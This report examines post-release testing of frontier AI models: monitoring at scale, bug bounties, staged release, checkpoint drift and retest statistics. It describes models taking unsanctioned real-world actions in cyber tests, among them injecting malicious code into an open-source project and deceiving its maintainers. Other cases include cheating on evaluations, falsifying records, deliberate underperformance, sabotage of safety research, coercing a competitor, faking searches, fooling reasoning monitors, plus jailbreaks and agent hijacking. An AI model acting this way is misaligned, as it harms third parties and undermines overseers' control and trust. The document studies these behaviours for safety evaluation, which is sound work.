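In post-release testing, which official documents call post-deployment assessment, evaluators continue or begin testing a model after its release. They can study the product that people actually use, and they no longer have a launch date to meet.

### What earlier tests cannot show

Before launch, evaluators can only attack the current version of a model's safeguards, and developers keep changing them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a new safeguard against using it to develop frontier AI, and by 11 June had changed how that safeguard behaved. Fable 5 also has a filter that passes some sensitive requests to an older model. Anthropic expected the filter to affect fewer harmless requests as testing continued after launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But loosening the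 filter may also let through more harmful requests, so a test of the original version soon goes out of date.

Public use also involves far more conversations than any test. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the public has ten million conversations a day, the failure will occur about 100 times a day. Users will also make requests that no evaluator thought of. However, someone still has to notice the failures among the ordinary conversations.

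A model can become more capable without further training, because people build new software around it and give it more computing time. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. In April 2026 it also reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform, had identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite AISI's first countermeasures. Before launch, evaluators can test a model with current agents and tools, but not with the ones that outsiders will build six months later. This also complicates regulation. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that any legal duty to test would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

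Attack methods also improve after a model's release. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. Developers could not have tested earlier models against this attack before launch, but they can now try it on every model they still offer.

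### The main forms

| Form | Who does it | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat evaluation | institutes and private evaluators with special access | changes in the model, its safeguards or the tools around it | usually needs the developer's cooperation |
| Test of a public model | anyone with an account or a downloaded copy | what ordinary users can get | safeguards may hide the model's full ability |
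| Bug bounty | outsiders whom the developer pays for each flaw they report | ways around the safeguards | people look for the flaws that earn money |
| Incident report | whoever discovers harm or a near miss | failures that nobody thought to test for | it comes after the event |
| Monitoring | the developer | misuse and misbehaviour in real use | outsiders can't see the traffic |

Evaluators often return to a model because they have built a harder test. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no entry point planted for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost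 $168.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Organisations can follow that advice whatever OpenAI does, so a finding that comes too late to affect a launch can still help them protect themselves.

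Bug bounties can run before and after launch. Anthropic used one, along with other methods of attack, to test Fable 5's cyber safeguards before release, and concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible. After release, a bounty can be open to anyone with an account and run for as long as the developer is willing to pay.

Monitoring is the only form of post-release testing that covers real use directly, and its main difficulty is scale. If a model had ten million conversations a day and at most 100 were real cases of the targeted problem, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. Developers therefore often use a filter that needs little compute first, then review the flagged conversations more carefully.

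Anthropic used this method on its own test and training records in 2026. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations. Staff later found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a filter over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that it flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

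Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. A developer relying on such after-the-fact monitoring could have a serious failure in its records and not know it.

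### Who has adopted it

The US testing centre has agreements with at least five developers that cover testing models both before and after public release. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the centre can test in classified environments.

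By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST gives no separate figure for post-release tests and mentions no schedule for repeating them. The agreements show that companies accept post-release testing in principle, but it is unclear how much of it the centre does.

AISI has tested public models since spring 2024 and published its first results that May. It doesn't need a developer's permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. METR, a private evaluator, has published similar reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

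The European code of practice has the most detailed duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to keep gathering evidence after release about whether a model's risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, incident forms, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

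- the most capable released version of the model
- its visible reasoning, where this exists
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code's exemption for models similarly safe to earlier ones applies here too. Companies may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and may not retaliate against evaluators who test and publish responsibly. The ban on retaliation matters because attacking a model's safeguards would often break the developer's ordinary terms of use.

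The code also sets deadlines for first reporting a serious incident to the authorities. A signatory has two days after learning that its model may have contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to people's health. These deadlines are much firmer than the rule on evaluators, since a company could argue that two or three evaluators are an adequate number.

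### AISI's cyber tests of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and let the agents use the internet, mainly so they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

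Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The five remaining models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are rough guides at best because the runs were not independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on people being careful.

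#### Whether the models were already released

Both models were already in use outside their companies. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted organisations on 26 June. AISI stressed that the configurations it tested were not commercially available. This is an important limit on the findings for Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but additional filters. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to its partners without those filters, so AISI's caveat is less reassuring for that model.

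#### What earlier tests had found

Evaluators had seen milder versions of this behaviour. In June Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low. It also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated some awareness that these actions were wrong. On 21 July, a week before discovering the incident, AISI reported that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations. AISI said one attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

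Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as it found in its own four incidents. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Some of AISI's July runs had a similar flaw, because an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The error explains only part of the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

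AISI could have run the same tests before launch, given the final model, the new range and enough time. The tests didn't involve real customers or the deployed filters. They are therefore good evidence that evaluators keep finding important problems as their tests improve, but weaker evidence that a model has to be public before anyone can find them.

#### The follow-up

The investigation took far longer than any testing window on record. AISI and Anthropic published their analyses on 23 October, 87 days after AISI discovered the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the nine Mythos 5 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the worst run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13%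 for three other models.

AISI used the incident to design a test for other models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios they had built, and found the same kind of misconduct in models other than Mythos 5. In a separate replay of the original incident, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test more often.

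Anthropic had by then launched Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not been able to test beforehand. When Ticong reported on the launch in September, Anthropic had not yet completed its review of AISI's transcripts. So a thorough investigation can take longer than a developer needs to replace the model.

#### What the developers changed

After its own incidents and AISI's, Anthropic added a faulty exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests and strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its test environments. It also set security requirements for partners who test unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and Ticong reports that it paused some external cyber evaluations. In a simulation of Anthropic's worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement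 because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced changes in response to GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of unsanctioned attack in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A public finding about one model evidently does not guarantee that its successor will behave better.

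AISI is also adding tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route to its own evaluations. It has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. Evaluators who test powerful models with the filters off need these protections both before and after launch.

### Staged release and Project Glasswing

Developers can also give selected users access to a model before releasing it to the public. This lets developers learn from real use while few people can misuse the model, and they can still adjust the next stage of the release based on what they learn.

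Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced the model and Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies and infrastructure providers use the model to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic began with a small group and later expanded access to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Axios reports that broader access depended on whether Anthropic could build sufficient safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new filters.

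The public therefore got a model of this class nine weeks after the first partners did, more than twice the European figure of 20 business days. AISI used part of that time to test a newer, stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Its results came out about a month after the limited release, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported, so Anthropic could still take them into account when it designed Fable 5's filters.

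But the arrangement did not fully test what the public would get. Fable 5 was a newer model than Mythos Preview, and it depended on filters that Anthropic was still building. Glasswing's members were vetted defenders who were not trying to get around those filters. They were looking for flaws in software rather than in the model, so they might report strange behaviour they came across, but they had little reason to look for it.

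In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that developers should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, rather than on pre-deployment tests. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring internal use. Long tasks on connected systems had been hard to test in 24 hours.

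This is strong evidence that a day of testing was too little and that monitored use can reveal what a test misses. But Anthropic found the problem internally, before any customer had the model, so the case supports a cautious first stage much more than letting the public discover a model's faults.

Staged release also works only if the developer is prepared to stop between stages. If it has already fixed the public launch date, the first stage does little more than give favoured customers early access. Repeated authorisation would help, because someone would have to approve each expansion based on the latest evidence.

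### When harm comes before the finding

The main objection to relying on post-release testing is that somebody may already have suffered harm by the time an evaluator finds the problem. How much harm depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds:

harm before a fix = harm per hour × (hours to detect the problem + hours to respond)

In AISI's July tests, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the first security alert came on the morning of 28 July. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour. If detection took 72 hours and the response took one, halving the detection time would have reduced the total by almost half, compared with less than 1% for halving the response time. A developer that wants to rely on fixing problems after release should therefore put most of its effort into finding them quickly.

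The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. This is reasonable for spam, fraud or bad medical advice, where each case harms a few people and a quick fix prevents most of the total. It is less reasonable for a biological attack or the failure of a power grid, because a single success could be catastrophic and a fix the next day would come too late. For those risks, post-release testing can support thorough testing before launch but can't replace it.

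Defenders of post-release testing reply that a developer can restrict, patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In June 2026, new US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government lifted the controls by 30 June, Kumari reports, and Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 to approved US organisations and Fable 5 to wider use. Anthropic can also fix some faults without retraining. Before Fable 5's launch, it found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and it largely corrected this by changing the standing instructions in its Claude app.

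The reply works well for faults that a developer can find and is willing to fix. It is weaker for a model that thousands of businesses depend on, because withdrawing it would be expensive for the developer and its customers. Withdrawing a model also cannot take back a working attack that someone has already obtained from it.

#### Open weights

The reply fails almost completely for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded one can run it without filters and train it further. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch.

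Safeguards built into a model's weights may not last either. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect did not necessarily last when someone trained the model further to undo it.

Post-release tests are useful because they give defenders some warning. In cyber tests, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, cyber abilities like those of Mythos Preview would reach downloadable models between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough because the gap might be longer for an unusually capable model or different in biology. But a hospital or software company could use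 those months to fix the flaws such a model would find.

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights could also start by offering the model only on its own servers, let outsiders test it there for several months, and publish the weights if they found nothing too dangerous. Competitors might publish first, and some customers want a model they can run privately from the start. But the developer could still withdraw the model during those months, and it would have more evidence before deciding whether to publish the weights, which it can't reverse.

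## Whether the tested model matches the one people use

A test result describes one version of a model, run with certain safeguards, tools and prompts. People often end up using something different, for four reasons:

- Later training changes what the model can do, usually for the better.
- Later training changes how the model behaves.
- The tester's version has no safeguards, or unfinished ones.
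- Users find better tools and prompts than the tester did.

Each remedy for short testing windows leaves some of these gaps open.

| Remedy | Main gaps | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Longer test of the finished model | users' later tools and prompts, and any last-minute fixes | understates ability |
| Early checkpoints | further training, unfinished safeguards, users' later tools and prompts | understates ability, overstates what ordinary users can get, and may be wrong either way about behaviour |
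| Embedded assessment | further training, if the evaluators leave before release | understates ability and may be wrong either way about behaviour, though the evaluators can ask what will change |
| Tests at set stages | training since the last test, and limited elicitation in light tests | understates ability and may miss new misbehaviour |
| Post-release tests with an ordinary account | filters, usage limits and unannounced updates | understates the model's full ability but is close to what users get |

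An early helpful-only checkpoint may be weaker than the released model, which would lead a tester to underestimate what the released model can do. The checkpoint also doesn't refuse requests, so the tester overestimates what an ordinary user could get from the released model. These errors don't cancel out, because the first is about the model's capabilities and the second is about users' access to them.

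### How much ability changes before release

The best public comparison of two versions of one model is for Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI first tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that would take a human about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. It never completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network built around industrial equipment. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

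According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Project Glasswing's members received the newer checkpoint on 7 April. If so, AISI's published pre-deployment results came from a weaker model than the one Anthropic released.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks this was partly because they used scores from the early version.

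AISI's ten attempts per network were too few to show on their own that the model improved. If the two checkpoints were equally good, luck would produce a difference as large as 3 against 6 about 37% of the time, and one as large as 0 against 3 about 21% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). Taking both networks together lowers the figure to about 7%, which is still above the usual 5% threshold. Epoch AI's wider set of benchmarks is much stronger evidence of improvement.

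Few other public documents allow this kind of comparison. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview but reported only the highest scores, as it did for Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell how much the snapshots differed. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports results only for a "near-final release checkpoint". miclchen warns that the checkpoints outsiders test could differ meaningfully from the public models. There is therefore too little public data to estimate how much ability a typical model gains between an outside test and its launch.

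### How much behaviour changes before release

Behaviour can change much more than ability, and in either direction. OpenAI compared misconduct and "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how somebody might grade or monitor it, in the released o3 and an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoint came from late in the reinforcement learning that built up the model's skills, before any safety training.

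| Scenario | Misconduct, late checkpoint | Misconduct, released o3 | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a reason to falsify safety records | 95.2% | 0.7% | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| The model learns that a high score would count against it | 1.7% | 10.8% | 23.5% | 54.5% |

A tester who had only the earlier checkpoint would have been far too pessimistic about falsified records and too optimistic about deliberate underperformance. OpenAI does not yet know why o3 improved so much on falsified records. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about being graded.

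The differences are so large partly because a whole stage of safety training came between the two versions. Later checkpoints should differ less. In one test, two unreleased checkpoints of Mythos Preview each took over a task in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine AI safety research. Anthropic reports that the earlier checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Despite the improvement, a tester would have reached much the same conclusion from either checkpoint.

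Sometimes nobody outside the company can compare the tested model with the final one. Andon Labs, a testing company, put an earlier version of Mythos Preview in charge of a simulated vending-machine business. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Based on its own tests, Anthropic expected the final model to behave at least somewhat better, but said it regretted being unable to give Andon Labs access to that version. Anthropic may well be right, but Andon Labs' finding is about a version that Anthropic did not release.

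An early checkpoint can also look safer than the released model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow, flawed task makes it misbehave much more widely. In open models, the problem typically appeared only after the model had done 75–100% of its learning on the task. In five of seven cases, stopping at an earlier checkpoint avoided the problem completely. A tester who received that checkpoint would have seen a model that was nearly as good at the task and showed no sign of the later misalignment. Researchers set up this kind of training to provoke misalignment, so the result does not show how often ordinary post-training causes it. But it is a good reason to retest behaviour even when ability has almost stopped changing.

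### Testing with and without safeguards

Testers need both a version without safeguards and the finished product. Anthropic tested both for its September 2026 release, using Mythos 5.1 to assess the model's underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to assess what general users would experience. It stated which version each result came from.

The tested model and the one people use can give very different results. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on two benchmarks that measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. But according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the public version will not build proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that show an attack works. A tester with an ordinary account might therefore get a very low score and underestimate what the model can do.

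The low score would be accurate for most users on launch day, but it would be a poor guide to what could happen if someone bypassed the filters, stole the weights, or misused a trusted account with looser restrictions.

Charnock and colleagues point out that usage limits may also prevent a tester from collecting enough results to be statistically significant. If an account allowed ten long agent runs a day, a tester would need 20 days to try each of 200 tasks once. Running each task five times would take 100 days, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

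Filters can also make it unclear which model the tester is measuring. An older model usually answers the requests that Fable 5.1's cyber filters flag, so a public score on hacking tasks could mix two models' work unless the tester can see which one answered. A model's behavior depends on the product too. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because of the safety instructions there. A business that builds its own product on a model may not use the same instructions.

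Test results are harder to interpret when safeguards are unfinished than when they are missing. If a tester breaks a draft filter, the developer may fix the flaw before launch, in which case the result makes the product look less safe than it will be. But if the developer loosens the filter, an attack that failed against the draft might work against the released version.

#### Changes after release

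Even a test of the public product can go out of date without the tester knowing. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined how companies identify the models they serve. Google offers a name that always points to the latest stable version of Gemini, so two tests that use this name may test different models. A company can also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself, such as by storing the weights less precisely to save computing power. Of the seven hosting companies in the sample, only Together AI disclosed this precision for each deployment.

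Outsiders usually can't tell whether a closed model's behaviour changed because it has new weights or because the developer runs the same weights differently. A developer could make the cause much easier to identify by giving every version a fixed identifier and keeping old versions available. The hosting company Replicate already does this, using identifiers computed from the content of each version.

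### Better tools and prompts

Testers and users can get very different results from a model even when its weights haven't changed. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which an open model from the Qwen family was given a set of programming problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts passed. The model solved 12.45% of the problems, but 79.38% in a separate run whose prompt named the required functions. The low score was mainly due to incomplete instructions. The model had no chat training, and an experienced tester would probably notice such a problem in a frontier model, but the case shows how misleading a quick test with one prompt can be.

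Computing time has a similar effect. For its main comparison of cyber skills, UK AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task and gives it simple software. This makes results comparable over time, but AISI says it understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. On the simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects scores would rise further with more. Recent models benefit the most from a higher limit.

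Better models may also gain more from the same tool. Anthropic gave two models files to keep notes in while they played the card game Slay the Spire. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. A tester therefore can't measure how much a tool helps last year's model and add that amount to the new model's score.

In all these comparisons, the researchers chose the tools. No public study appears to follow one unchanged frontier model for months after release and measure how much users' own tools improve it. Such a study would help developers decide how much safety margin to add to their test results.

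More elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the prompts may suit those tasks unusually well. To avoid this, UK AISI refines prompts on one set of tasks and scores models on another.

### What a short retest can detect

A tester who worked on an early checkpoint can rerun the tests on the release candidate, as in the last week of the example calendar. How small a change the retest can detect depends mostly on the number of tasks. If each version tries its own set of *n* independent tasks once, and both succeed at a rate of about *p*, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

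margin = 1.96 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, this margin is about 20 percentage points, twice the margin for 200 tasks. A model that improved from 50% to 62% could therefore look unchanged in the 50-task test.

Using the same tasks for both versions helps because some tasks are simply harder than others. With separate sets, one version might get more of the hard tasks by chance. With the same set, that source of luck disappears, and only the tasks on which the two versions get different results matter. If *d* is the share of tasks with different results, and the overall change is small, the formula becomes:

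margin = 1.96 × √(*d* ÷ *n*)

Two closely related versions will usually agree on most tasks. The table assumes that they get different results on 20% of them.

| Number of tasks | Margin with separate tasks | Margin with the same tasks | True change needed for an 80% chance of detection, same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 12 points | 18 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 6 points | 9 points |

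Suppose the checkpoint solves 100 of 200 tasks. The release candidate solves 27 that the checkpoint failed, but fails 13 that the checkpoint solved, for a total of 114. The seven-point rise is larger than the six-point margin, so it is probably real. If the tester had used different tasks for each version, the same rise would have been within the ten-point margin.

A true change exactly as large as the margin has only about an even chance of showing up as significant. The last column is there because a tester who wants to be fairly sure of catching a change needs more tasks than a calculation based on the simple margin gives.

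The tasks have to be independent. Ten attempts at one simulated network show how reliably a model can attack that network, but they are not the same as one attempt at each of ten networks. The tasks also have to be hard enough. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could not reveal any improvement in a later version.

Rare misbehaviour is much harder to retest. If a model commits no sabotage in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A fall from 12% to 7%, like the one between Mythos Preview's checkpoints, would need about 260 independent runs of each version to exceed the margin of error. A week may be long enough to run that many short scenarios, but probably not to read all the transcripts carefully.

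### Models that recognise tests

An early start gives testers more time to build realistic scenarios, but a model may still recognise them as tests. It may also recognise more tests as its training goes on, as o3 appeared to, which can make results from early and final versions harder to compare. The final version might behave better than an early checkpoint because training improved it, or because it recognised more of the tests. Testers should therefore record how often each version seems to recognise a test, along with how it behaves.

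Realistic scenarios may not stay convincing for long. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI asked four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, to distinguish records of its own staff using Claude Code from test runs of ordinary tasks. They did little better than chance. Newer models did clearly better than chance in a similar exercise for Anthropic's later system card, where Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and Mythos Preview 78%, though the two exercises may have differed in detail.

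A model can also suspect a test without saying so. Mythos Preview said it might be in a test in only 12% of the scenarios checking for unprompted sabotage, far less often than its accuracy at identifying tests when asked would suggest. The outside testers therefore advised caution about their finding that it never sabotaged research unprompted.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, its misbehaviour deserves more weight than its good behaviour. After investigating the July 2026 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. One of their reasons is that some models write the same thing during real use. A model that attacks whenever it believes its surroundings are simulated could do serious damage if it is wrong.

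#### Using data from real use

Real conversations are a promising source of tests because they weren't written as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations and has a new model continue them. The researchers checked the method against later use and found that it would have caught the one new kind of misbehaviour in the period they studied, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. One success can't show how often the method would miss misbehaviour.

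The largest prediction errors came mostly from differences between the replay and the real product. Conversations also change over time. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between deployments. Part of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions the developer gives the model. The method's forecasts should therefore improve if developers use recent conversations.

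OpenAI used a related method for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic replayed coding sessions from just before a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 whichever model's sessions Anthropic used, but the size of the difference depended heavily on that choice.

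Outside testers rarely have such records. Customers' conversations are private, and even METR's team inside Anthropic cannot see them. AISI's use of its own staff's coding sessions is a good partial solution, although a government institute's work is not typical. Developers could also run an outsider's tests on real conversations and share only the totals, but the outsider would have to trust or audit them.

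### When an early result still applies

Developers already apply earlier results to later versions. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* covers a near-final checkpoint and a version released in December 2024. OpenAI decided that its earlier frontier tests still applied because the base model was the same and later training had brought only incremental improvements, such as better formatting. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi objected that much of the published data did not describe the model OpenAI had released.

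This kind of reasoning is acceptable under three conditions, and o1 clearly met only the first.

#### The same training lineage

The later version should come from the same pre-trained model and continue from the tested checkpoint. Two models with similar benchmark scores can have different weaknesses if their training histories differ. Anthropic partly relied on a looser comparison for Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Fable 5, a model it had already assessed. Opus 5 could still be better at something dangerous, so this sort of comparison needs separate tests for each risk.

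#### A limited amount of further training

There is no agreed limit, and "incremental" is too vague for an outsider to check. A developer could state how much computing power the extra training used, what subjects it covered, and whether it introduced new rewards or methods.

The subject matter of a model's further training may say more than the amount about whether earlier test results still apply. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* relies on earlier worst-case tests for a new set of models because their extra training contained no added biological or cybersecurity data. This argument is sensible for those abilities but would be much weaker for behaviour, since emergent misalignment can spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones.

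#### A retest that passes

The tester should decide beforehand how large a change would be acceptable, based on how far the checkpoint was from a capability threshold. The release candidate should pass only if the measured rise plus its margin of error stays within that limit. Suppose the limit is ten points, and a retest on the same 200 tasks shows a rise of three. With a six-point margin, the true rise could be up to nine points, so the model passes. With only 50 tasks, the margin grows to 12 points, so the true rise could be up to 15 and the model fails. If the rule were "no significant difference", the model would pass both times, and testers could make it easier to pass by using fewer tasks.

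A matching score is not enough to show that two models are the same, because their outputs can still differ. In a check for *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, researchers added a stray bracket to between about 10% and 60% of a model's programming answers. The AI judge's score changed by at most 0.24 percentage points, although the share of answers that were valid code fell as low as 39.9%. The researchers recommend keeping the answers, the judge's inputs and verdicts, the settings, and checksums of the model files. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, which lets a tester confirm later that two files are identical.

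Developers can also use a quick retest to support a slower study that they don't have time to repeat. Anthropic ran its expert biology tests of Mythos Preview on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, then used automated scores to argue that the released model had comparable abilities. This is a reasonable way to use a short window, but Mythos Preview had already reached top scores on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, and two versions with top scores may still differ in ways that matter to an expert.

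Results of safeguard tests should carry over only if the filters are also the same. Even a result that meets all three conditions needs an expiry rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. UK AISI lists several changes that could justify a new test, including web search, a longer memory for each conversation, and an option for customers to train the model further. A developer can add any of these without changing the weights it originally released.

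## Whether a finding can still change the launch

A developer can launch a model whatever a tester finds, even if the tester has the right version, good tools and plenty of tasks. Whether the result matters depends on the tester's leverage, which can come from the law, a contract, publicity, or the developer's own wish to fix faults.

Legal power is the strongest of these. An authority that has it can forbid a release or order a company to withdraw a model, even if the company disputes the evidence. The testing institutes don't have this power. AISI relies on voluntary agreements, and the US centre tests models that companies choose to submit, although its parent, the Commerce Department, enforces export controls.

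A contract can give a tester enforceable rights against the developer. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced for outside evaluators cover access and publication, but none lets an evaluator delay a launch.

Bad publicity can make a launch embarrassing, but a tester bound by confidentiality can't warn the public about an unannounced model. The publicity therefore tends to come at or after launch, when it mostly affects the next version.

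The remaining kind of leverage is influence over a developer that wants to hear about faults. It is formally the weakest, since the developer can ignore the tester, but it probably accounts for most of the recorded fixes.

### Faults that outsiders reported and developers fixed

In May 2025 AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf and launched that July. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and that some of the reports led to engineering fixes. At least part of that work came before the launch.

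The US centre's best-known finding about Agent came slightly later. CAISI had early access, but it found two security flaws by attacking the released version. An attacker who combined them with text designed to hijack the agent could control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. The finding led OpenAI to fix the flaws within one business day, but it came too late to change the launch.

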